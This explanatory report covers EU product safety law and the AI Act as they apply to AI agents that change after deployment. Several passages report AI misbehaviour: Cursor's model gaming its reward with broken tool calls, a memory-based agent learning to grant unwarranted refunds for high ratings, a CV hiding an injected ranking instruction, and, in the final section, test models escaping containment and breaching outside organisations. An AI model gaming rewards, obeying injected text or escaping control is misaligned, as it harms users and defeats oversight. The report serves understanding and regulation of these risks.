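# Minimum safety standards for deployed AI agents, and how standards for systems that change differ from those for static products

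## What is a safety standard, and how does it work for a static product?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools such as web browsers, code or payment systems, without human approval of each step. Companies use agents to handle customer complaints, screen job applications, write software and process invoices. Because agents take actions as well as produce text, governments and standards bodies are working out what safety requirements they should meet and how to check that they do. Much of the existing material comes from product safety law, which legislators wrote for goods such as toys, kettles and machine tools. That law depends on a product keeping the design that its maker tested, but agents often change after deployment, in their underlying model, tools, permissions or stored memory.

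### What makes a system an agent

Suppose a shopper tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken. A chatbot that only produces text can explain the returns policy. An agent can find the order in the customer database, check the purchase date, send a refund through the payment system and open a ticket for a member of staff if something looks wrong. The agent can therefore pay the wrong person by mistake, whereas the chatbot can only misinform the shopper.

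Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, treat the use of outside software as the critical difference between an agent and a language model alone. They describe an agent as a system that splits a goal into smaller tasks, uses tools to do them, carries out the intermediate steps without asking permission for each, changes something outside itself (a file, a bank balance, someone's inbox) and adjusts its plan when it sees the results. Agents range from those that ask for confirmation before every action to those that complete the whole task without asking.

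The same language model can power both a chatbot and an agent, so testing the model alone reveals little about whether the agent is safe. An agent consists of a model plus its instructions, tools and permissions. Often one company develops the model and another builds the agent on top of it. The EU's 2024 AI Act does not define "agent", but Nannini and colleagues argue that agents clearly meet its definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment.

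### Law, standard, guidance and certificate

People use "safety standard" to mean at least four things, and the differences matter to any company deciding what it must do.

A law is binding. In the EU, the European Parliament and the Council (which represents national governments) adopt product laws, and national authorities enforce them. A kettle, for example, falls under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014), the Low Voltage Directive, which each member state has written into national law. Authorities can penalise a company that breaks such a law, stop its sales and order it to recall products it has already sold.

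A technical standard is a document in which a recognised standards body describes how to make, test or manage something. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards. In Europe the recognised bodies are CEN for general matters, CENELEC for electrical ones and ETSI for telecommunications. Standards are legally voluntary, but customers may require them in contracts, and a company that does not follow one will need another way to show that its product is safe.

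Guidance explains how an authority or an industry group thinks companies should act. An important example is the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), which explains how EU product laws fit together. *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes the guide as not legally binding but key to interpreting the rules. A company may depart from it without penalty, but risks an authority or a court reading the law the way the Commission does. Voluntary codes of practice, such as the one the Commission has endorsed for general-purpose AI models, are similar to guidance.

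Firms can also pay a private certification company to audit them against a standard and certify that they meet it. A firm without a certificate may lose a contract, but no authority will pursue it for that. Some firms think the law requires a certificate, but more often they mistake the certificate for proof that they comply with the law. Many AI companies cite ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages its AI work. The European Commission, in its published answers on AI standards, says that this standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. It has asked for a separate European standard to cover that system.

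### How EU product law divides the work

The EU's method of tying voluntary standards to binding law goes back to a dispute over a French liqueur. According to the Commission's Blue Guide, the European Court of Justice's *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979 let a member state keep out another's goods only if they failed "essential requirements". Legislators applied this idea in 1985 by introducing a new type of law that states only the essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. Some 27 directives of this type came to cover entire industrial sectors, compared with about 700 of the older, more detailed kind. In 2008 the EU added common rules on assessment, marking and enforcement, and called the whole system the New Legislative Framework. The AI Act follows the same model.

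An essential requirement states the result a product must achieve but not how to achieve it. For example, the law requires a kettle to protect its user from electric shock but does not specify how thick the insulation must be. This keeps the law from going out of date whenever materials change, but it leaves manufacturers unsure how much insulation is enough.

Harmonised standards fill that gap. They are European standards that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the Commission's request to turn legal requirements into technical ones. Once the Commission has checked a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the product now has to show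 that it falls short.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard aims to cover, and only to the extent that the manufacturer has applied the standard. Following the ISO or IEC original is not enough, even where the European text derives from it. Using a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that takes another route has to demonstrate that its own solution meets the law. This is expensive for most manufacturers, and under the 1985 model it more often than not involves an outside assessor.

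### From hazard analysis to recall

A company designing a new electric kettle first works out which laws apply, then analyses the hazards, including shock, scalding and fire if the kettle boils dry. The Commission's Blue Guide calls on the manufacturer to identify all the risks the product may pose, decide which essential requirements apply as a result and document the reasoning. The company still has to do this if it follows a harmonised standard, because the product may have a hazard that the standard does not cover. For example, a kettle that takes commands from a phone might have such a hazard. The Commission counts safety-related cyber risks, and the risks of a lost connection, as part of product safety.

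The company designs the kettle, normally to harmonised standards, and tests it. It then carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets the requirements that apply to it. For a kettle, the manufacturer can do this without any outside body checking the product before it is sold. Under the EU's Low Voltage Directive, it compiles a technical file with the risk analysis, drawings, calculations, test reports and a list of the standards it applied. It must also run production so that the kettles match the file. It then puts the CE marking on every kettle, signs a declaration of conformity for the model "on his sole responsibility", and keeps the documents for ten years. The CE marking is the manufacturer's own claim that the kettle meets the requirements, and an authority can check that claim later.

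For riskier or more complex products, perhaps a machine tool that could crush an operator's hand, the law may require the manufacturer to use a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The notified body charges for this service. The European Commission's *Notified bodies* page explains that the manufacturer can choose any body with the right designation.

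The usual method for products made in series has two steps. In the first, EU-type examination, the notified body examines the technical design, a specimen of the product, or both, and issues a certificate if the type meets the law. It does this once. In the second, someone checks that the machines leaving the factory match the approved type, which is much cheaper than examining each machine against the law from scratch. EU law offers legislators a menu of eight procedures, or "modules", lettered A to H, and they pick from it according to the risk. These are the main routes:

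| Route | Who examines the design | What ties each unit to the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Module A | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's own production control |
| Modules B and C | A notified body, once per type | The manufacturer's own production control |
| Modules B and D | A notified body, once per type | A production quality system that a notified body assesses |
| Modules B and F | A notified body, once per type | A notified body tests every product or a statistical sample |
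| Module G | A notified body, for each unit | The same examination |
| Module H | The manufacturer, under a quality system that a notified body assesses | The same quality system |

Under Module H, the notified body judges the company's quality system for designing and building products, and does not itself certify a type. A variant, H1, adds an examination of the design for cases where the quality system alone seems insufficient.

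The manufacturer has to complete all of this by the time it places the product on the market, meaning when it first supplies that individual unit in the EU. The Blue Guide calls this the most decisive point for applying the law. The unit has to meet the rules in force on that day. If legislators tighten the rules a year later, the distributor can generally still sell the kettles it has in stock, while new ones from the factory have to meet the new rules. Once a kettle reaches its owner, it no longer counts as a new product under the law, and the rules mostly don't cover what the owner does with it.

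Authorities keep some control over products already on sale or in use through market surveillance, in which national bodies check whether those products comply with the law. They can demand the technical file, order a recall, and warn one another about dangerous goods through an EU rapid alert system. But in a coordinated check of nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products, 42% lacked details that the law requires, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). Missing details, such as a contact in the EU, do not show that the products were dangerous, but an authority that cannot find out who is responsible for a product will have trouble getting it recalled.

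The framework is also under review. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission has grouped its reviews of the New Legislative Framework, market surveillance and standardisation under the name "European product act". Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 the Commission was still preparing a draft law on non-compliant imports, which would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a surveillance fee and centralise enforcement.

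### The tested design and the unit in use

The procedure assumes that the unit in use matches the design the manufacturer tested, which seldom needs stating for a product like a kettle. A test on one specimen is evidence about the next hundred thousand because they have the same parts and are subject to the same physics. The parts will wear, but a competent designer can foresee how and allow for it in the hazard analysis.

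The law also covers products that change. Under the Blue Guide, a repair with an equivalent part does not require a new assessment. A modified product counts as new when all three of these conditions hold: the change alters the original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee; it creates a new kind of hazard or a higher level of risk; and someone then supplies the product again, or puts it into service where the law covers that too. The Commission applies the same test to software updates. The test leaves some room for changes that a manufacturer plans for at the start. But it presupposes that a change is a distinct event, made by an identifiable person who can check whether the old assessment still holds.

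The shop's refund agent doesn't fit this picture well. Suppose two shops buy the same agent on the same day. One connects it to its warehouse system and lets it refund up to €50, while the other gives it access to the company mailbox and sets no limit. Six months later, the provider has replaced the underlying model, and each agent has built up a memory of past customers. The two may now handle the same complaint differently, and neither is quite the system the provider tested. An inspector checking the unit against the type would first have to decide what counts as the type.

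Nannini and colleagues find this worry across the legal scholarship on agents. The AI Act is based on the assumptions of a discrete technical object, a static level of risk and fixed roles for the companies involved, and each of these is harder to maintain when a system adapts, hands work to other systems and acts through a chain of tools. The start of the procedure is also difficult for agents, because the Commission says the 1985 approach suits only products that are similar enough to share common requirements and have hazards that can be standardised. A kettle's maker can list most of what might go wrong, but an agent's hazards depend on what its user asks for and what it can reach, and the provider may know neither in advance. Some changes in an agent's behaviour also happen without anyone deciding to make them, in which case nobody may notice that the agent in use no longer matches the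 tested design.

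## How does an AI agent change after deployment?

In most deployed agents built on language models, the model doesn't learn from each day's use. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets through training, and these usually stay the same from one conversation to the next. The agent still changes, because its other parts can change and because a company can replace the model with another.

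### Why fixed weights do not mean fixed behaviour

Each time the shop's refund agent handles a complaint, the software around the model, called the harness, gives the model a text containing standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the customer's message and perhaps notes from earlier cases. The model uses this text to choose its next action. If someone adds a line to the instructions, or the agent saves a note that customers give high ratings after a refund, the text will be different next time and the model may act differently.

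Companies have practical reasons not to change an agent's weights. Many firms that build agents rent a model over the internet and have no access to its weights. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) notes that updating the harness is especially popular for these agents. Retraining also takes a lot of data and computing power, and one model usually serves many customers, so teaching it one customer's habits would affect all the others. Saving notes to a file takes little computing power, and each customer can have a separate file.

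"Adaptive" therefore has to cover more than changes to a model's weights. Nannini and colleagues read the AI Act's phrase "adaptiveness after deployment" broadly, to include accumulated memory and adjustments in response to feedback.

### Retraining the model

The coding tool Cursor is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training by reward, to retrain its model, Composer, on live use. The company collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into scores and adjusts the model's weights to raise those scores. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so someone who uses Composer in the morning and evening may be using two different versions.

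Each cycle produces a distinct version, which gives Cursor a record. But Cursor does not choose everything the model learns. At first it discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Because those calls never earned a bad score, Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor caught the second habit through monitoring and changed the scoring.

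Deployers may retrain a system too. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) describes a hypothetical HR department that periodically retrains a screening tool on the latest twelve months of job applications. The retraining may slightly shift how the tool performs across demographic groups, even though it looks like routine maintenance.

Retraining can weaken safety even when the training material contains nothing harmful. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025), every model tested became less safe after training on tasks it had generated itself. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained on those tasks.

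### Replacing the model

An agent usually requests a rented model by name. Some names refer to one fixed version, while others are aliases that the model's developer can point to a newer version at any time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) followed one alias, DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A shop whose agent used that name would have received each new release without changing its own code.

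The agent's provider can often avoid this by requesting a fixed version. All nine model developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or numbered version names, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. Release notes seldom state whether a new version will behave like the old one, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a deployer's ordinary change control misses another company's model release, because the deployer did not make the change.

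A newer model is usually better on average, but it may fail on cases that the old one handled well. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) documents this across several model families. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measures it for models that judge how relevant search results are. Upgrading from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0, two versions of a Chinese model, lost 22.6% of the older version's correct judgements. Going back to an older version can also lose correct judgements. With one scoring method, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of them, but downgrading again lost 21.8%. These models were grading documents and not using tools, so the rates may not apply to agents, but they show why a company should check individual cases as well as the average.

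The effect of a new model also depends on the harness. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same model upgrade raised one coding agent's score by more than twice as much as it raised the score of either of two others. The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting their data, so they treat it as a hypothesis to test. According to *Build or Adopt?* (2026), which covers an agent that tests in-car displays at Volvo, a new model may break a task down differently, stop earlier or later, or repeat an action that the old model performed once.

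Very little of the original agent may remain after a few such changes. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic model and got a new harness at the same time. It kept its identity and memory, so its owner would presumably still call it the same agent.

### Editing instructions, tools and permissions

Prompts and settings are much easier to change than models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three edits that the company made to its coding agents in spring 2026:

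- On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, because some users faced very long waits.
- On 26 March it changed how the agent clears old reasoning from idle sessions. A bug caused the agent to keep discarding its reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to write less. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance.

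Anthropic had fixed or reversed all three changes by 20 April. The company knew what it had changed and when, and had full access to the system, but its tests did not at first reproduce the problems users were reporting. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline and were hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. A deployer that saw only the agent's output would have found the problems harder to diagnose.

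Settings can have large effects on what an agent does. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), raising the effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from medium to extra high increased the number of tool actions from 24.2 to 43.4, with the same weights and harness. Changing the harness can also affect which cases an agent succeeds on. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared two harnesses around the same Qwen model on 570 cases, with three attempts at each, and counted a case as a success if at least two attempts succeeded. The results differed on 134 cases (23.5%). Overall success rates were close, since one setup alone succeeded on 75 of these cases and the other on 59. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

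Deployers can also change an agent's settings. In one of Schnurr's examples, an HR department uses the vendor's settings to lower the score applicants need to be shortlisted. A shop might raise the refund agent's limit from €50 to €500. The agent may reason exactly as before, but its worst mistake would now cost ten times as much. Whoever makes such a change can log it, but people outside the company may never hear of it. Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety filter as a "silent update" even if the model's weights stay the same.

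### Memory and self-editing

Once someone turns on an agent's memory, the agent changes through ordinary use. Its stored notes are a rough record of those changes, but reading them may not reveal which note will cause trouble.

Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its past cases and how customers had rated them. Its safety stayed stable until round 60, then fell sharply. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it linked refunds with good ratings. They tested it with only ten queries every ten rounds, so the timing is approximate. In a separate experiment, they let a coding agent save strategies from ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material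 raised the rate to only 66.9%.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on seven different models experience of harmless web and household tasks. All seven then carried out more of the harmful tasks in safety tests. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate of harmful browser requests rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with additional instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the increase came mostly from the content of the memories, not from the extra text distracting the model. The researchers argue that records of completed tasks make an agent more likely to act and give it little guidance on when to refuse. Adding examples of refusals made the agents safer, but they then also refused some harmless requests.

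*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the risk grows with the amount stored. The researchers give the example of a medical assistant that includes one diabetic patient's details in a reply to another. In each of two simulated workplaces, they fed office assistants a stream of about 4,000 harmless interactions. After every 200, they gave each assistant the same 40 test requests. They counted a violation only if the same model behaved safely without memory. The violation rate typically rose as memory grew, reaching about 30% to 50% in designs that searched widely through old material. It stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%, in a design that favoured recent items. These figures apply to the 40 test requests and do not show how often an assistant in a real office would go wrong.

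Some agents also rewrite their own instructions, memory rules or tools. Das and colleagues tested three recent models in a simulated personal assistant, searching for sequences in which harmless requests led the agent to make an edit that later caused a safety failure. In the sequences they found, self-editing agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while matching agents without this ability failed none. This gap exaggerates the effect, because the search favoured tests that the unedited agent passed. Across all the tests tried during the search, self-editing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and those that could not edit themselves failed 833 (24%). Self-editing also raised task completion in the 720 tests from 35.7% to 47.2%, so companies have a reason to allow it.

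Harmful edits can be hard to spot. In one case from the same study, an agent's tool began removing private details only on request instead of by default. When Shao and colleagues used software to improve a coding agent's workflow automatically, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow merely made three attempts and combined them into one answer, but the combining step tended to favour more detailed answers, including harmful ones.

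### Changes outside the agent

An agent may also behave differently because its surroundings have changed. A website might move its checkout button, or customers might start asking about a product recall. The agent's version history will not show these changes. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes a way to study one such case, in which different tools become reliable partway through a task while their descriptions stay the same.

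A change in an agent's surroundings can look like a change in the agent. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, covering the period before its collapse. The running total of violations rose whether or not the agent had memory. The researchers attribute this to the growing volume and sensitivity of the emails, but a running total can only go up, so the test does not show how much the emails mattered. Still, someone who had watched only the agent with memory might have attributed the whole increase to memory.

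An agent's surroundings also include other AI systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and other vendors' systems use that estimate to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The risk system's vendor releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update would probably not require a new assessment if judged alone. But the ward system now receives estimates that its vendor never tested it with, and its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

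Gradual changes that nobody decided on are often called behavioural drift. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) applies the idea to teams of agents, in which a coordinating agent might slowly come to favour some of the others. The paper's estimates of how quickly this happens come from a simulation, so they are not evidence about deployed agents.

### Comparing the changes

Reversing a change is sometimes harder than making it. A company can quickly restore an old prompt if it kept a copy, but an old model may no longer be available. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic withdrew its Claude 3 Haiku model from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. Memory is harder to repair because harmful content that an attacker plants there can spread and survive a clean-up, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). Restoring the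 agent also will not recover the money it has already refunded.

| Kind of change | Does someone decide on it? | Can the deployer see it in advance? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Yes, but nobody chooses everything the model learns | Only if the deployer does the retraining or receives notice | Yes, if the old weights still exist |
| Replacing the model | Yes, usually the model's developer or the agent's provider | Only with notice or a fixed version | Only while the old version remains available |
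| Editing prompts, tools, permissions or safeguards | Yes, the provider or deployer | Yes for its own edits; often not for the provider's | Usually |
| Memory that builds up | Someone switches it on, but rarely chooses what the agent stores | Mostly not | Partly; harmful content may have spread |
| Self-editing | Someone allows it, but the agent makes the edits | Only if a person reviews edits before use | Yes, if earlier versions exist |
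| Changing environment | Sometimes, but usually someone with no responsibility for the agent | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Change in a linked system | Yes, the other system's provider or deployer | Only with notice | Only with the other party's help |

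## What does EU law require of an AI agent?

The EU AI Act sets requirements according to what an AI system is for, and it has no separate category for agents. A company's duties therefore depend mostly on the job it gives its agent, and less on how much the agent can do or how often it changes.

The European Commission explains on its AI Act help desk that the existing definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" cover agents. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, as the language models behind most agents do. The model's developer therefore has one set of duties and the agent's provider has another, and sometimes one company has both.

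### Three agents, three sets of duties

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including harmful manipulation and social scoring. High-risk systems must meet the full safety requirements. Some other systems, such as chatbots, only have to disclose that they are AI. The rest face almost no requirements, and the Commission estimated when it proposed the law that they made up 85% of AI systems.

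A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Or it may have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Office agents are more likely to be high-risk in the second way.

Nannini and colleagues work out which EU laws apply to common kinds of agent. Most of these agents share the same basic design, but their duties differ widely:

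| Agent | What it does | Main duties under EU law | What could change its category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Looks up orders, answers customers, pays refunds | Telling customers that they are dealing with AI; data protection law | Using it for credit or some insurance decisions would make it high-risk |
| Hiring | Screens and ranks CVs, interviews applicants by chat, drafts rejections | All the high-risk requirements; data protection law, including its limits on automated decisions | Restricting it to a narrow task, such as booking interviews, might take it out of the high-risk category |
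| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Transparency rules; the Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into digital products | Giving it a safety role in running an electricity network could make it high-risk |

The coding agent may well have the most dangerous tools of the three. With access to a company's live systems, it could delete a customer database in seconds. It still falls into a lighter category than the hiring agent, because Annex III lists uses that threaten people's safety or rights, regardless of what a system's tools can do.

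A change in permissions can also move an agent between categories. Suppose an employer buys an agent that only books interviews. Its provider may be able to avoid high-risk status under an exception for systems that work in a listed area without posing a significant risk, provided it documents its reasoning and registers the system. If the employer then connects the agent to its applicant database and asks it to rank candidates, the agent almost certainly becomes high-risk, and the employer may legally become its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

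### What the draft guidelines say about purpose

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to decide whether a system is high-risk. The draft's general principles do not mention agents or systems that pass work to one another. They base classification on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and sales materials.

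This matters most for agents that companies sell as able to do almost anything. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough. For example, a provider could not exclude hiring there while its advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

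On this reading, many general office agents would be high-risk unless their providers clearly limited them. The test works less well for linked agents, because a provider can describe the purpose of its own agent without knowing which other systems will use the results, as in Schnurr's hospital example.

The Commission issued the draft for consultation, so the final wording may differ. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Guidance on agents is at an earlier stage. The Commission's help desk calls its thinking on them "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had published nothing specific on agents by early 2026. In November the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing agents as a possible topic for its advice (Uuk, 2026,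 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### When the high-risk rules start

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring;
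- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Until December 2027, the provider of a hiring agent has no legal duty under the Act to meet the requirements described below. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type after that date without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent's provider may soon lose this exemption, because replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change.

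The amending regulation also contains a rare mention of agents in EU law. It lists "agentic AI" under "emerging AI technologies" in a set of codes that show which technologies a notified body is competent to assess, but it does not define the term.

### What the requirements mean for a system that acts

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out the requirements for high-risk systems. They apply both to a system that scores CVs and leaves the decisions to a recruiter, and to an agent that also rejects most applicants and invites the others to interview. It is harder to make the agent comply.

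**Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify and reduce known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, for as long as the system is in use. For an agent, this means considering its actions, such as sending a rejection to the wrong 300 people, as well as its answers, such as a poor score. Nannini and colleagues argue that the provider's first job is to list everything the agent can do, which data it moves, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. The draft European standard on risk management also calls for providers to take the system's autonomy and adaptiveness into account.

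**Data (Article 10).** The data for training and testing the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must check it for bias. A provider that rents its model from another company usually cannot inspect the training data. To address this, the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its model, tools or other components, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not. Article 10 also barely covers memory. The notes an agent saves about past applicants can affect its later choices, but they are not training data in the usual sense.

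**Documentation (Article 11).** Before selling the system, the provider must write a technical file showing that it meets the requirements, and then keep the file up to date. For an agent, the file would have to cover the instructions, tools and permissions as well as the model.

**Logs (Article 12).** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how it works. The Act does not specify what an agent's log should contain. An investigator could not tell from an agent's messages why it rejected someone, and would probably need each tool call and its result, along with the version of the model, instructions and memory in use at the time.

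**Information for deployers (Article 13).** The provider must supply instructions covering the system's abilities, limits, accuracy and known risks, and any changes the provider has planned in advance. The deployer often chooses an agent's tools, so useful instructions would state which combinations of tools and permissions the provider tested. The deployer would then know when it is using a combination that wasn't tested.

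**Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, override its output and stop it. The Act does not require a person to approve every action, which would remove much of the point of using an agent. But an agent may take dozens of steps while its overseer reads about one of them, and stopping it does not undo actions such as sending an email. A sensible approach is to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as rejecting an applicant. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning may produce agents that evade oversight.

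**Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The system must perform at an appropriate level throughout its life and resist attacks. If it keeps learning after it goes on sale, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased results feed into later decisions. A hiring agent that saves notes on which candidates a recruiter liked could create such a loop, although it is not settled whether saving notes counts as learning. Agents can also be attacked through the material they read. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the agent to rank that CV first. Nannini and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing limits on an agent's permissions outside the language model. If the applicant database itself blocks the agent from deleting records, a hidden instruction cannot cause the agent to delete them.

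Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Regulators have not tested this legal argument because the requirements do not apply yet. It is persuasive for Articles 9, 12 and 15, which cover the system's whole life. A provider that cannot tell how its agent has changed will struggle to show that its risk analysis still describes the agent in use.

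Deployers also have duties. An employer using a high-risk hiring agent must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent and keep its logs. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it, and update the assessment if relevant details change. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until January 2027.

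### Agents that are not high-risk

The online shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk. Article 50's transparency rules require that customers be able to tell they are dealing with AI, and that AI-generated content carry marks that software can detect. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. The bans on manipulation and other harmful practices also apply. The shop and the provider must also help their staff learn about AI, but the 2026 amendments clarify that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

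The Act does not require anyone to analyse the refund agent's risks, log its payments or put a person in charge of it. The shop could remove the €50 limit without breaking the Act. Other laws fill some of the gap. For example, data protection law applies to the order history that the agent reads, and consumer law still entitles customers to their refunds. The shop also has a financial reason to be careful, but it has less reason to worry about harm to outsiders, such as people who receive hundreds of mistaken emails from its agent.

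Which authority supervises the agent depends on who built the agent and its model. Under the European Union's amended rules, the AI Office is generally the sole supervisor if one company or corporate group develops both. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and certain systems in law enforcement, finance and the courts. If a start-up builds the same kind of agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises it. National authorities also supervise most deployers, so a single complaint about the refund agent could involve both a national authority and the AI Office.

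### Duties on the underlying model

The developer of a general-purpose model has duties whether or not anyone uses the model for something high-risk. It must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

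Developers of the most advanced models have to do more. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can designate other models, and may consider their autonomy and use of tools in doing so. The developer must evaluate the model, protect it against theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including those from cyberattacks and loss of control.

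Most large developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the part that requires a company to decide who oversees, owns and monitors a risk, and who provides assurance that the controls work. Signing the code has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, notes that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

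These duties help the refund shop only indirectly. The developer might test whether its model can carry out a cyberattack, but would have no particular reason to test whether it pays refunds to the wrong people.

### The escaped test agents

The first incidents to seriously test the rules for AI models involve agents that no customer was using. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a closed test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

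The Commission began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies, MLex (2026) reported. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. A company can be fined for refusing such a request or giving misleading answers, a lawyer told The Next Web.

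On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Some lawyers argue that this exempts the incidents, since both happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an agent's escape from a laboratory does not fit that description well.

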